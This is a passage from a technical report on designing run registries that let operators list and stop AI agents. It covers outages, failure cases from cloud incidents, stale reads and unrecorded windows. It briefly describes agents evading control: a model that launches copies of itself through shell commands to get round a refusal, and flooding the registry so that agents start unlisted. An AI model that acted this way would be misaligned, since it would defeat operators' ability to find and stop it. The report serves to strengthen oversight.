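or about 8 seconds a month. But replicas usually run the same software with the same configuration. If just 1% of each replica's downtime comes from faults that hit all three at once, those faults add 26 seconds a month, more than three times the independent figure. A bad update that disables all three for an hour uses up the 8-second allowance for 37 years. Five replicas would let the registry survive the loss of two machines instead of one, but would do nothing about a fault they all share.

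A London-area data centre had such a fault on 20 October 2026. Google Cloud (2026) traced the outage to two redundant controllers that did not start the emergency generators when the mains supply failed. Both ran the same logic and read the same sensors, which detected voltage on a supply line that engineers had disconnected for repairs. The site lost power when its batteries ran out.

A shared fault can also disable the tools for stopping agents. If the registry, control plane and administrator logins all use one database, a failure of that database may leave the operator unable to see which agents are registered or to stop them.

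### One side of a partition

During a partition, only the control planes cut off from the majority of replicas need a rule for handling new agents. Suppose the three replicas are in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon, and Oregon loses contact with the other two. By the CAP theorem, a control plane that can reach only Oregon must either refuse to start new agents or start agents that registry readers elsewhere cannot see.

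Suppose a control plane in Oregon accepts new agents while it can't reach the registry. An operator in Virginia who needs to stop agents can then read an up-to-date list of committed records that omits every agent started in Oregon since the connection was lost, with no sign that any are missing. The registry should therefore also show when it last had contact with each control plane, so that the operator knows where unlisted agents might be.

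Brewer (2012) argues in *CAP Twelve Years Later* that designers who handle partitions explicitly can get some consistency and some availability. According to Verma's summary of the article, a partition is in practice a time limit on communication, and when it expires, a program must either cancel the operation or proceed and risk inconsistency. A program that retries forever has in effect chosen to cancel. The time limit also determines how often the outage rule applies. If a control plane waits only 50 milliseconds, a brief disk stall can trigger the rule, but if it waits a minute, parent agents may sit idle for most of that time before they learn that they can't spawn children.

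The rule can differ by operation. *CAP Twelve Years Later* notes that a system can allow operations that are easy to reconcile afterwards and refuse those that are hard. Adding the missing record later is enough for an agent that summarised a document in a sandbox, but it doesn't recover the money if the agent sent a payment.

### Agents that are already running

A running agent needs its model and tools for its next step, but not the registry. Cloud engineers similarly distinguish the control plane from the *data plane*, which does the work itself. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that control planes tend to have more components, so they are more likely to fail. When the registry is unreachable, an operator can refuse to start new agents and still let existing ones finish.

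Leases can undo this separation. Agents that renew their leases every ten seconds can't do so while the registry is down. If the registry deletes every lapsed record when it recovers, thousands of running agents disappear from the list at once. If each agent instead stops when its lease lapses, a short registry outage stops all work on the platform. Some operators may want this, because it prevents agents from running for long without contact, but they should choose it deliberately. Otherwise, the registry can extend every lease by the length of the outage and mark the agents as unconfirmed until they report.

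Running agents may also ask to start child agents, which count as new starts. A refusal should return quickly with a clear reason, so that the parent can do the work itself, wait, or end. A model that receives only a vague error may keep trying. If it can run shell commands, it may launch another copy of the agent program directly, which an outage rule in the control plane wouldn't catch.

Outages that block new work sometimes disrupt running work too. Google Cloud (2026) reported an incident in Oregon on 20 August 2026 that lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes. Customers could not provision new resources, and many services already in use slowed down or returned errors.

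### AWS, October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, AWS customers in Northern Virginia had trouble launching virtual machines for 14 hours, although the original fault lasted less than three. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) attributes the fault to the automation that maintained the network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

Several copies of a program were updating these addresses independently. One copy, which was running unusually slowly, checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it applied the plan, another copy had installed a much newer one. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan, and the other copy's cleanup routine then deleted the slow copy's plan because it was out of date. This left the database's regional name with no addresses, and the automation couldn't repair it.

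EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each physical server and renews it with a check every few minutes. The checks depended on DynamoDB. As leases lapsed, EC2 stopped considering the affected servers for new virtual machines.

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's addresses disappear and lease checks begin to fail |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the addresses, and EC2 begins to re-establish leases |
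| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the lease managers |
| 5:28 am | Every server has a lease again, and some launches succeed |
| 6:21 am | Network settings for new machines fall behind |
| 10:36 am | Network settings catch up |
| 1:50 pm | Launches are back to normal |

Recovery was slow because so many servers needed leases at once that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. Restarting the lease managers emptied their queues, which let them make progress again. The backlog then moved to the system that configures networks, so for several hours some new machines started without a working connection.

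Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout, but some clusters built on them in Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, became unavailable. The clusters' credentials expired during the outage, and Redshift's automation tried to replace the affected machines but couldn't launch new ones. AWS restored the last of the clusters at 4:05 am on 21 October.

Leases help EC2 track changes of state such as shutdowns and reboots, and a server without a lease needed a new one before EC2 could process further changes for the surviving machines on it. If a run registry had the same dependency, agents could keep working through an outage while the usual way of stopping them failed.

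AWS disabled the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition between the copies. It also said it would test the lease recovery process and limit incoming work according to queue length.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each API request (a request from one program to another) is authorised and within its quota. According to Google's report, reproduced by its customer Ventrata in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a new feature had reached every region two weeks earlier. Google had released the code one region at a time, but no policy had yet triggered the faulty part. Then a policy with blank fields was inserted and spread worldwide within seconds. Service Control read the policy, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

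Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large us-central1 region, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database that held the policies. Service Control lacked random delays between retries, which would have spread out the requests. Full recovery in that region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes, while engineers limited restarts and sent some traffic to other databases.

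Google (2025) reported that the main incident lasted three hours and did not affect streaming and infrastructure resources already in use. GitLab, whose software-development platform depends on Google Cloud, recorded 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption in its *Incident Review* (2025). Some of Google's own products took longer to recover. The last was Vertex AI Online Prediction, a service that runs AI models, which recovered at 6:18 pm Pacific time, seven and a half hours after the incident began, according to the copy of Google's updates in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025).

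Google's status page was also down, so the company's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

Afterwards, Google promised to add random retry delays, spread policy data gradually, and keep its monitoring working when its main products fail. It also promised to make Service Control fail open, so that a failed check would no longer block the request.

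EC2's lease manager tracks physical servers and Service Control checks permissions and quotas, so neither is an agent registry, and a run registry might be simpler and recover faster. But a registry that blocks starts also sits in the path of each request, and it can develop the same kind of backlog if it uses leases or retries. In both cases, a forecast based only on how long engineers needed to fix the original fault would have been far too short.

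Google's decision to fail open is harder to apply to a run registry. If a quota check fails open, a customer may use too much of a service for a few hours, but Google can measure the excess and respond later. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks what new failures any such fix might make possible. Failing open in a run registry could let an agent start without the record that may be the only way to find it.

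### When the registry comes back

Retries can keep a repaired registry from recovering. Suppose the registry in the invented example fails just as the 1,000 agents on the third level request their 10,000 children. The control plane resends each unanswered request every second and ignores replies that arrive later than that. When the registry returns, it commits 2,000 records a second in order of arrival:

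1. In the first second, it commits 2,000 records, and those agents start. The other 8,000 requests time out, so the control plane sends them again.
2. The old copies are still ahead in the queue. The registry spends the next four seconds committing them, but every reply comes too late.
3. The registry then reaches the second copies, which are already at least four seconds old, so those replies come too late as well.

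After the first second, the registry is running at full capacity but no more agents start. It also lists 8,000 nonexistent agents as "starting". In this example, all 10,000 agents would start within five seconds if the control plane accepted late replies.

Random delays reduce the rate at which the control plane sends retries. If it spreads the 10,000 retries over 20 seconds, the registry receives about 500 a second, a quarter of its capacity. Many programs also double the wait after each failure, a technique called *exponential backoff*, but requests that failed at the same time will still be retried at the same time unless the waits are also randomized. A control plane that has backed off to one-minute waits can leave agents waiting for up to a minute after the registry has recovered.

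A *bounded queue* rejects new requests once it is full. If the registry can handle 2,000 writes a second and requests expire after one second, queueing more than about 2,000 is pointless because the rest would expire before the registry reached them. But callers retry rejected requests later, and unless each tree has its own limit, a runaway tree will fill most of the queue.

### Regional registries and local logs

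A separate registry in each region can confine an outage to that region, provided the registries don't share a fault. Google deployed Service Control regionally but replicated one bad policy to every region within seconds. Regional registries therefore need separate software releases and gradual configuration changes as well as separate machines.

Regional registries also need spare capacity. When the London-area zone lost power in October 2026, work moved to neighbouring zones and saturated them, and some regional control planes stalled because they were still calling components in the failed zone. If three registries each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, moving its load to the other two takes each to 105%. A stopper still can't read the failed registry's list, although it can tell which region's list is missing.

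A local log lets some agents start while the registry is unreachable. The control plane writes the agent's record to a nearby disk, waits for the flush, starts the agent, and sends the record to the registry later. This adds little overhead, but it isn't a commit if a commit must survive the loss of a machine. If the log is on the control plane's machine and the agents run elsewhere, one failed disk can leave them all without records. Keeping each record on the machine that runs the agent is safer, because a fault that destroys the record will then often end the agent too.

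Until the registry returns, the stopper can see these records only by connecting to the machines that hold them. The operator therefore needs a list of those machines and a way to log in that doesn't depend on the registry. After the outage, the control plane should send the stored records at a limited rate to avoid another overload, starting with those for agents that are still running.

A log that the control plane uses only during outages may also fail when it is needed. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* warns against systems that behave differently in normal operation and during failures. Hochstein notes that it is hard to test how a system will behave during recovery. The control plane can avoid a separate outage mode by always writing each record to the local log before writing it to the registry. On a solid-state drive, this adds less than a millisecond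 to each agent's start.

### Whether to refuse or run

Refusing to start new agents when the registry is unreachable causes an outage that people notice, so users complain, alarms go off, and someone repairs the registry. If agents run unrecorded instead, everything may seem to work, and the operator may discover the gap only when a stop order misses an agent.

Failing open also removes the limit on a runaway tree when the tree itself has overloaded the registry. If the registry could commit only 500 writes a second and agents were allowed to start after a timeout, more than half of the hypothetical tree's agents would start without committed records. An attacker could get unlisted agents just by flooding the registry, and an agent able to send enough requests might do the same by accident.

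There are also strong reasons to let new agents run during an outage. An agent may be handling hospital bookings, watching for break-ins or keeping a warehouse supplied, and refusing to start it does more harm the longer the outage lasts. Operators may even need agents to repair the registry, and those agents can't help if they can't start until the registry works. AWS's engineers similarly had to restore some of their own internal tools before they could continue their recovery.

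Standard reliability advice also points towards running. Treynor and colleagues recommend making dependencies asynchronous where possible, so that they don't accidentally become critical. A run registry is a poor fit for this advice if the operator has made it critical on purpose. The question is then whether a particular agent needs a record before it starts, and a simple comparison helps to answer it. Let c be the cost of refusing one agent, q the probability that someone will need to stop it while it is unrecorded, and d the extra damage it would do because the stopper couldn't find it. Refusing is cheaper if

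q × d > c.

The operator can only estimate q, and an estimate from ordinary days will be too low, because an attack or a runaway tree can cause a registry outage and the need for a stop order at the same time. The operator has more control over d, because it can limit what an agent can do before it is recorded. Similarly, a bank may let a cash machine that has lost its connection pay out a small amount, which limits the loss if the account is empty.

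An operator could write the rule like this:

| What the agent could do before it is recorded | If the registry is unreachable |
|---|---|
| Compute in a sandbox with no outside connections, spawn nothing, and end within a fixed time | Start it, with a local log |
| Make changes in one system that someone can reverse | Start it with a local log, up to a fixed number of agents and for a fixed period |
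| Spawn agents, send money or messages, change permissions, or run code with open network access | Refuse it |

The controls on the agent have to enforce these categories. An agent that is instructed not to spawn but has tools that allow it to belongs in the bottom row. An agent with read-only access doesn't necessarily belong in the top row, because if it can read private files and send web requests, it can leak them. The operator could also let an agent boot but block its actions until its record commits, though the agent would then get nothing done during a long outage.

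For necessary work that falls in the bottom row, an operator can register spare agents before any outage and keep them idle. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* recommends the same approach for servers, running enough of them that the service can survive a failure without launching new ones. While the registry is down, the control plane can give a task to a spare agent, which already has a committed record. That record won't show the new task, so the control plane should write the task to the local log. Spare agents cost money while they wait, and a long outage may use them all up.

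A person may have to decide whether a refused agent is important enough to run anyway. The operator should name that person in advance and give them a way to approve individual starts without the registry. Each approval should have an expiry time and go in the local log with the approver's name, so that someone can check on the agent even if the registry stays down.

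## Calculating how many agents run unrecorded when registration is asynchronous

When agents start before their records commit, the list lags behind for as long as new agents keep starting. Little's law, with the unrecorded window in place of the lifetime, gives the average number that it lacks:

average number unrecorded = starts per second × mean unrecorded window in seconds

If the window in the invented example is 2 seconds, about 2,222 agents (1,111 × 2) are running unlisted at any one time during the burst. Each agent in the tree makes about two tool calls before it appears in the list, or roughly 22,000 calls in total.

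If the window is the same for every agent, the number at any moment is the number of starts in the previous 2 seconds:

| Time since the burst began | Agents started | Agents unlisted | Share unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2,222 | 2,222 | 100% |
| 4 seconds | 4,444 | 2,222 | 50% |
| 10 seconds | 11,110 | 2,222 | 20% |
| 12 seconds | 11,110 | 0 | 0% |

So the faster an operator reacts, the less complete the list is.

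An average start rate is also misleading here. If agents at the bottom level start at 4,000 a second, 8,000 are unlisted at the peak, but using the run's average start rate over an hour gives an estimate of about six.

### The parts of the window

A record goes through up to five stages between an agent's start and the stopper's screen. The control plane may hold it in a buffer to send it with others. It may then wait in a queue at the registry, and after that it has to commit. It still has to reach the replica that the stopper reads, and the stopper's tool may show a cached copy of that replica's list. The 2 seconds in the example could break down like this:

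| Part | Assumption | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's buffer | The control plane sends a batch every 2 seconds | 1,000 ms |
| Queue | The registry is slightly behind | 440 ms |
| Commit | One quorum write | 10 ms |
| Replication | The record travels to the replica that the stopper reads | 50 ms |
| Reader's cache | The stopper's tool refreshes every second | 500 ms |
| Total | | 2,000 ms |

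On average, the buffer and the cache each add half their interval to the window, because a record can arrive at any point in that interval. In this breakdown, the write accounts for 0.5% of the window, so faster disks would barely shorten it, while sending batches twice as often would cut it by a quarter.

Means can be added this way even when the parts affect each other, but percentiles can't. A busy registry tends to have a long queue and slow replication at the same time, so the worst windows can be much longer than the sum of the separate averages.

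In the earlier example of a registry that commits only 500 writes a second, synchronous registration kept agents from starting until their records were committed. If the agents start first, 6,110 of them are already running at second 10 with their records still in the queue, and the queue does not slow the tree's growth.

### The sender's buffer

OpenAI's *Processors* documents a buffer of this kind in the company's published toolkit for building agents. The buffer sends *traces*, which are records of agents' actions that developers use for debugging. It isn't a run registry, but an operator without one might be tempted to use the traces as a list of running agents.

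By default, the program queues records in memory and exports them every 5 seconds, or sooner if the queue is 70% full. The queue holds 8,192 records, and when it is full, the program drops new ones and logs a warning. If the receiving server fails, the program tries to send a batch three times, waiting about one second and then about two, before giving up. The agents keep working throughout, which is reasonable for debugging data because few developers would want a logging fault to stop their agents.

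A trace covers a whole workflow and enters the queue when the workflow starts. The steps within it, called *spans*, enter the queue only when they end. If a child agent appears only as a span, the server receives its record after the child has finished, so the child runs unrecorded for its whole life, however often the program exports.

Traces and spans also share the queue. Suppose a single process ran the entire invented tree, with one trace per agent and one span per tool call, and each export of 128 records took 100 milliseconds. The queue would fill about three seconds into the burst. The program would then drop most new records, including those of newly started agents. A run registry that uses this kind of pipeline needs a separate queue for starts, so that tool-call records can't cause start records to be dropped.

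Some pipelines have several buffers in a row. OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance* lists a delay of 5 seconds in the program that sends the records and another 3 seconds in Data Prepper, which processes them before storage. A record that just misses both exports can spend about 8 seconds in buffers alone.

### Probabilistically bounded staleness

The operator of an eventually consistent registry may want to know how long a committed record usually takes to reach the other replicas. *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums* (Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2012) introduces a way to estimate this for databases modelled on Amazon's Dynamo.

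These databases send each write to all N replicas and report success once W of them have replied. They answer a read with the newest data in the first R replies. If R + W > N, every read shares at least one replica with every write, just as any two majorities overlap. Operators often choose smaller values of R and W for speed. Cassandra, a widely used database of this type, defaulted to N = 3 and R = W = 1 at the time.

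If a write reached W replicas and spread no further, a reader that picked R replicas at random would miss it with probability

C(N − W, R) / C(N, R),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For N = 3 and R = W = 1, this is 2/3. In practice, the write continues to the other replicas, so the probability falls with time. The probability that a read sees a write if it begins t seconds after the commit is called *t-visibility*.

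To calculate t-visibility, Bailis and colleagues built a model named WARS after the letters they gave to four message delays: the write's trip to a replica, the acknowledgement's trip back, the read request's trip to a replica, and the response's trip back. A replica returns stale data if the read request arrives before the write does:

commit time + t + read request's delay < write's delay

Suppose an agent's record reaches replica A after 1 millisecond and replica C after 40. A's acknowledgement arrives at 2 milliseconds, and the record commits. At 12 milliseconds, a stopper requests the list, and the request reaches C at 13 milliseconds. C hasn't received the record yet, so if its reply arrives first, the stopper gets a list without the agent.

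LinkedIn and Yammer, a social network for companies, supplied summary statistics on the latency of their production databases. Bailis and colleagues fitted probability distributions to these figures and simulated reads and writes. They also modelled replicas in separate data centres by adding 75 milliseconds to each remote message. For N = 3 and R = W = 1, the results were:

| Source of the latencies | Chance of a fresh read right after the commit | Wait for a 99.9% chance |
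|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, solid-state drives | 97.4% | 1.85 ms |
| LinkedIn, spinning disks | 43.9% | 45.5 ms |
| Separate data centres (modelled) | 33% | 113 ms |
| Yammer | 89.3% | 1,364 ms |

Right after a commit, a read from Yammer's database is more likely to return the new data than a read from LinkedIn's spinning disks, but Yammer's takes 30 times as long to reach a 99.9% chance. Yammer's median write took under 6 milliseconds, but one in a hundred took more than 131, so an operator who checked only the median would have missed the slow writes.

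The latencies came from production systems, but the staleness figures were simulated. To check the simulation, Bailis and colleagues ran a modified version of Cassandra on three servers with artificial delays and compared the predicted and actual shares of fresh reads. The error averaged 0.28% and never exceeded 0.53%. This is good evidence that the model works when its delay distributions are right, but weaker evidence about LinkedIn and Yammer, because neither company had recorded one-way delays and the researchers had to assume them.

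If these figures are a fair guide, replication is usually a small part of the unrecorded window. But an operator can't treat a 99.9% chance of freshness after 1,364 milliseconds as a maximum delay of 1,364 milliseconds. The figure is for one read of one record, and a stopper's list may need thousands. If 1,000 records each have an independent 99.9% chance of appearing, the chance that the list includes all of them is

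0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

and on average one agent is missing.

The percentage also doesn't limit how late the remaining 0.1% can appear, which could be after two seconds or two hours. The model covers only steady operation, so it leaves out a replica that has been cut off for hours. It also draws each delay independently, although an overloaded replica may be late with hundreds of records in a row. Delays are measured from the commit, so they exclude the time a record spends in the sender's buffer and the queue.

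A registry can guarantee a maximum number of unrecorded agents only if a replica does not return a list when it has not received messages from the others within the allowed time. This reduces availability, as the CAP theorem requires.

Stop orders are rare and can tolerate a slow read, so a simpler option is to wait for all three replicas when reading them. Such a read returns every committed write, and with Yammer's latencies, 99.9% of these reads finish within about 219 milliseconds. Ordinary reads and writes can stay fast. However, the read can't complete if one replica is down, and it can't recover a record if the only replica holding it was lost.

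### Stale lists under synchronous registration

With synchronous registration, buffering, queueing and committing the record all happen before the agent starts, so they no longer count towards the window. Delays from replication and the reader's cache still count. If the stopper in the example reads a copy that is 2 seconds old, the list is missing about 2,222 agents, as many as in the asynchronous case, even though each agent's record was committed before it started.

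Kubernetes has faced this problem for years. Its components read and write records through an API server, which keeps an in-memory copy of the data from etcd, called the *watch cache*. A stream of changes from etcd keeps the cache up to date. Each list has a *resource version*, a number that increases as records change.

How current a client's list is depends on the version it requests. According to the Kubernetes API documentation, a request for a record that names no version returns the most recent data, while a request for version "0" can return data of any age. Kubernetes' *KEP-2523* warns that a client that starts following changes from version 0 may receive much older data than it has already seen, because of a partition or a stale cache. After a reconnection, an agent that is still running could therefore vanish from the screen of someone trying to stop it.

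Up-to-date lists used to be expensive because the API server had to fetch every record from etcd and filter them itself. In a test with 300,000 small records, the median request took 10.5 seconds, long enough for the whole invented tree to start. Kubernetes' *KEP-2340* proposed a way to use the cache without risking a stale answer:

1. The API server asks etcd for the current version number, using a quorum read that returns no records.
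2. If the cache has already reached that version, the API server returns the list from the cache.
3. If not, it waits, and asks etcd every 100 milliseconds how far the stream of changes has progressed.
4. Once the cache has caught up, the API server returns the list.

If the cache takes too long, the API server rejects the request according to one part of the proposal, but reads from etcd instead according to another. In the test, the median request time fell to 0.5 seconds.

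The feature reached beta in version 1.31, announced in August 2024 (Kubernetes, 2024). After almost a year of use, Kubernetes reported that the cache became fresh enough within 110 milliseconds in 99.9% of cases and before a 3-second timeout in 99.999%. Massri and Różacki relied on the feature in their 130,000-node test.

A stopper can therefore get an up-to-date list with a delay of about a tenth of a second, but the stopper's tool must request it. A dashboard that requests version 0 or stores its own copy of the list can still show outdated information.

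The guarantee also depends on etcd reporting its progress correctly. A bug, fixed in versions 3.4.25 and 3.5.8, could cause etcd to send a progress report before the change that the report covered. The API server would then return a list without the newest record, and nothing would indicate that it was missing.

Kubernetes also has *controllers*, programs that watch the records and act on them, for example by replacing a failed pod. Each keeps its own cache. Kubernetes' *KEP-5647* (2025) reports that changes usually reach this cache within milliseconds but can take seconds or even minutes, and that operators couldn't see how far behind a controller was.

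In April, Kubernetes (2026) announced a check for four of these controllers. Each one stores the version number of its last write and doesn't act until its cache has reached that version. This prevents a controller from acting on a cache that lacks its own recent changes, but it wouldn't help a program that stops agents, because another program usually wrote their records. The stopping program has to compare its cache with the registry's latest version or read the registry directly. *KEP-5647* also proposes live reads before disruptive actions, which would include stopping a few thousand agents.

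### "Not found" in the EC2 API

AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* warns of a more dangerous mistake, in which a running virtual machine is reported as not found. After a customer successfully launches a machine, the next command that uses its identifier may return `InvalidInstanceID.NotFound` because the identifier hasn't yet spread through the system. A command to terminate the machine may return the same error, and the machine may still be running.

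If an agent is running but not yet registered, a program that treats "not found" as "already stopped" would report success and leave the agent running. The program should record the agent's state as unknown and keep checking until it confirms directly that the agent has stopped.

AWS advises customers to repeat the status query, first after a couple of seconds and then at increasing intervals of up to a few minutes. It also recommends pausing before the next command even if the query returns the right answer, presumably because that command may reach a part of the system that hasn't received the update yet.

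This advice suits virtual machines that run for days, but would be too slow for the agents in the example. If the waits double from 2 seconds, the queries come at 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62 seconds, and by the last one the agent has finished its minute of work. AWS doesn't give a maximum delay, so an operator can't work out the unrecorded window from the documentation. AWS also uses eventual consistency for searches in its Agent Registry, though delays matter less in a catalogue.

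### Pods that start before their records

Kubernetes usually records a pod before starting it, but it starts *static pods* first and records them afterward. Engineers have used static pods for years, so they show how this order works in practice. According to Kubernetes' *Static Pods* (2026), the kubelet, the program that manages pods on each node, starts them without involving the API server, then tries to create a "mirror" record there so that each pod appears in lists.

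The exception exists because the API server and etcd often run as static pods themselves, so they have to start before the system that would record them is running. An agent platform has the same problem if it uses agents to start or repair its own registry.

A static pod can run unrecorded for a period with no fixed limit. If the API server is down for an hour, a static pod that starts at the beginning of the outage runs for that hour without a record on the server. Other nodes and operators can't find it in the central list, although someone who logs in to its node can see it running.

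A static pod is also hard to stop after its record appears. If an operator deletes the record, the kubelet leaves the pod running and creates the record again. To stop the pod, someone has to act on the node. Kubernetes marks these records with the annotation `kubernetes.io/config.mirror`, and a run registry should similarly mark any agent that operators can see in the list but can't stop from there.

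### Agents that finish before they appear

Short-lived agents may end before their records arrive. If lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with mean L, and the delay before a record appears is always w, the share of agents that finish first is

1 − e^(−w/L).

These agents are unlisted only while they run, so their windows are shorter than w. The average time that an agent spends running and unlisted is L × (1 − e^(−w/L)), and this is the window to use in Little's law. For a 2-second delay and 1,111 starts a second:

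| Mean lifetime | Share that finish before their record appears | Average number running unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 3.3% | 2,185 |
| 10 seconds | 18% | 2,014 |
| 1 second | 86% | 961 |

The last row has the fewest unlisted agents at any moment, but 86% of its agents never appear in the list while they are running, so nobody could have used the list to stop them.

The formula doesn't fit the invented example, where every agent runs for exactly 60 seconds, so none would finish within a 2-second delay. An operator with logs of real agent lifetimes can instead count how many were shorter than the delay.

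Even after an agent has ended, its missing record can matter to someone who wants to halt the tree. The agent may have left children behind, and without its record there may be nothing to connect them to the rest of the tree. When the record arrives late, it can also list the finished agent as running, unless the control plane has sent the agent's end time too.

### Lost records

Some records never arrive. If a crash destroys 0.1% of the records in the example, about 11 agents stay off the list until they finish or someone searches for them. By second 12, all the other records have arrived. The list then has 11,099 entries, and nothing in it indicates that there should be 11,110.

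The average window barely changes. If a share p of records is lost and the rest take w seconds to appear, the mean window is

(1 − p) × w + p × L,

where L is again the mean lifetime. In the example, this raises the mean from 2 seconds to 2.06. An operator who monitors only the average would probably put the difference down to noise.

Lost records have a much greater effect on long-running agents. With the same 0.1% loss and a lifetime of eight hours, the mean window is about 31 seconds, nearly all of it due to lost records. Losses and delivery delay contribute equally at a lifetime of about 33 minutes. Beyond that, an operator would gain more by preventing losses than by speeding up delivery.

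Losses also tend to come in clusters. Suppose ten copies of the control plane share the work, and each keeps 2 seconds of records in memory. If one crashes during the burst, it loses about 222 records, and any of those agents on other machines keep running. One such crash in every 20 runs means an average of 11 lost records per run, the same 0.1%. Someone who plans for 11 missing agents per run would find none missing in most runs and about 222 missing in the run with the crash.

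### Growth within the window

Little's law also doesn't help much with a tree that is growing fast. Suppose each generation takes half a second to spawn the next. The root starts at time zero, its 10 children at 0.5 seconds, and the 10,000 agents of the fourth generation at 2 seconds. With a 2-second window, the root appears in the list just as its last descendants start. An operator who checks the list at that moment sees one agent, while 11,111 are running.

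The size of the unlisted tree depends on how many generations fit into the window. Halving the window to 1 second would leave the root with 110 descendants when it appeared in the list, making the unlisted tree about a hundred times smaller. If nothing limited the tree's depth, the list would always be four generations behind and show about one in 10,000 of its agents.

If a model that takes 2 seconds to respond spawns the agents, only one generation fits into the same window. An operator can therefore use the spawn logs to find the shortest time between an agent's start and its first child's start, and compare it with the window. If the window is shorter, parents appear in the list before their children exist, and someone who acts on the list may be able to stop the parents before they spawn.

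### Measuring the window

An operator can measure the unrecorded window from outside, without knowing in advance how long each part takes:

1. The component that hands each model its task logs the agent's identifier and the time.
2. A separate program, the *probe*, reads the list in the same way as a stopper would, with the same tool, login and region. It reads several times a second and logs when each identifier first appears.
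3. The operator subtracts the first time from the second. The clocks on the two machines may disagree, so the operator has to synchronise them or let the probe start some harmless test agents itself, in which case one clock gives both times.
4. Agents that never appear stay in the results. If an agent ended before it appeared, its delay was at least as long as its life. If a record still hasn't arrived by a cutoff well after the test, the operator counts it as lost.

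The probe's interval adds a small error. If the probe reads the list every 100 milliseconds, it can overstate a window by up to 100 milliseconds plus the time the read takes.

If the window is too long, timestamps from each stage can show where records wait. Kubernetes already provides some of this information. Its `store_resource_version` metric gives the latest version in a controller's cache, and an operator can compare that with the API server's version. Its `apiserver_watch_cache_read_wait` metric measures how long reads wait for a fresh cache. OpenSearch recommends monitoring the number of dropped records, because any count above zero means that a queue is full or the collecting program is short of memory.

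The measurement should cover the largest bursts and restarts, since a component that restarts has to rebuild its cache. Most agents in a large tree start in the busiest few seconds, but a probe that starts one test agent a minute mostly samples quiet periods. The percentiles should therefore weight every agent equally.

The mean alone can't distinguish a steady delay from a dangerous one. If 99% of records appear after 1 second and 1% after 101 seconds, the mean delay is 2 seconds, the same as if every record took 2 seconds. But in the first case, 111 agents of the invented tree would run for their full minute unlisted. A useful report gives:

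- the median window, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, and the longest window in the test
- the share of agents that finished before they appeared, and the share whose records never arrived
- the largest number of agents that were running unlisted at one moment
- the start rate during the test, and any failures that the operator caused on purpose

If no records are lost in a test of n agents, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, assuming losses are independent. For one run of the example, this limit is 0.027%, or three agents per tree. Crashes break the independence assumption, so the operator also has to crash a control plane in the middle of a burst and count the agents left without records.

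## Covering many agents with one registry write

A registry can hold a record covering each agent before it starts, without making every agent wait for its own write. Several agents can share one write, a single record can authorise agents that don't exist yet, an operator can record environments before they are needed, or a parent agent can keep the records of its own children. In the invented example, the first two designs reduce the registry's load by about 90%. However, not all four designs provide the name of every agent to whoever needs to stop them.

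Much of the evidence comes from Ray, an open-source framework that runs programs across many machines. Ray's *tasks* are function calls that may last only milliseconds and can start further tasks. Its *actors* are long-lived processes that keep their state between calls. Neither is an AI agent, but spawning tasks loads a control plane in much the same way as spawning agents, and tasks are often spawned at far higher rates.

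### Batching

In *batching*, the control plane collects start requests for a short time, sends the agents' records to the registry in one write, and starts the agents once that write commits. Asynchronous registration often uses a similar buffer, but it doesn't delay the agents while their records are in the buffer.

A simple version sends a new batch whenever the previous write finishes:

1. A request arrives, and the control plane writes its record at once.
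2. Requests that arrive during the write wait.
3. When the write commits, the control plane starts the first agent and writes all the waiting records together.

In the example, about 11 requests arrive during each 10-millisecond write. The control plane makes 100 writes a second, or 1,000 for the whole tree instead of 11,110. The average agent waits 5 milliseconds for the write in progress and 10 for its own, so four levels add 60 milliseconds instead of 40. If the bottom level starts at 4,000 agents a second, each batch grows to about 40 records, but there are still 100 writes a second. One connection can handle these writes, but would need 111 seconds to write the records one by one. These figures hold only if a write of 40 records takes no longer than a write of one, which an operator should test.

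Waiting longer saves more writes. If the control plane collects requests for 100 milliseconds at a time, it needs only 100 writes for the tree, but the average agent waits 60 milliseconds, or 240 milliseconds over four levels. A fixed timer also delays an agent for no benefit when no other requests arrive.

*Ownership* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2021), a paper on Ray's current architecture, notes that Ray's older designs could have batched task submissions to reduce the load on their schedulers, but that this would have added latency. The paper doesn't measure how much.

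Batching works less well when several control planes share the load. If ten control planes split the starts evenly, each receives only about one request every 10 milliseconds, so most batches contain one or two records. A parent that requests all ten children at once avoids this problem because its requests already form a batch. Writing each group of siblings together takes 1,111 writes for the tree, and no agent has to wait for unrelated requests.

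If the registry commits either the whole batch or none of it, a crash before the commit leaves neither records nor agents. A crash just after the commit can leave up to a full batch of records for agents that never started. If the registry can commit part of a batch, the control plane has to check each agent's record before starting that agent. One malformed record may also cause the registry to reject the batch, which delays every agent in it. The control plane should then split the batch and try again.

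The list loses almost no detail. Each agent still has its own record, but agents in the same batch share a commit time, so a reader can't tell which requested registration first.

### Spawn permits

A registry can also record permission to start agents instead of the agents themselves. Call this record a *spawn permit*. It authorises a bounded number of starts under a named parent, and it might look like this:

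```
permit      P-0417
parent      agent 23
machine     host 8
children    at most 10
start by    12:00:05
```

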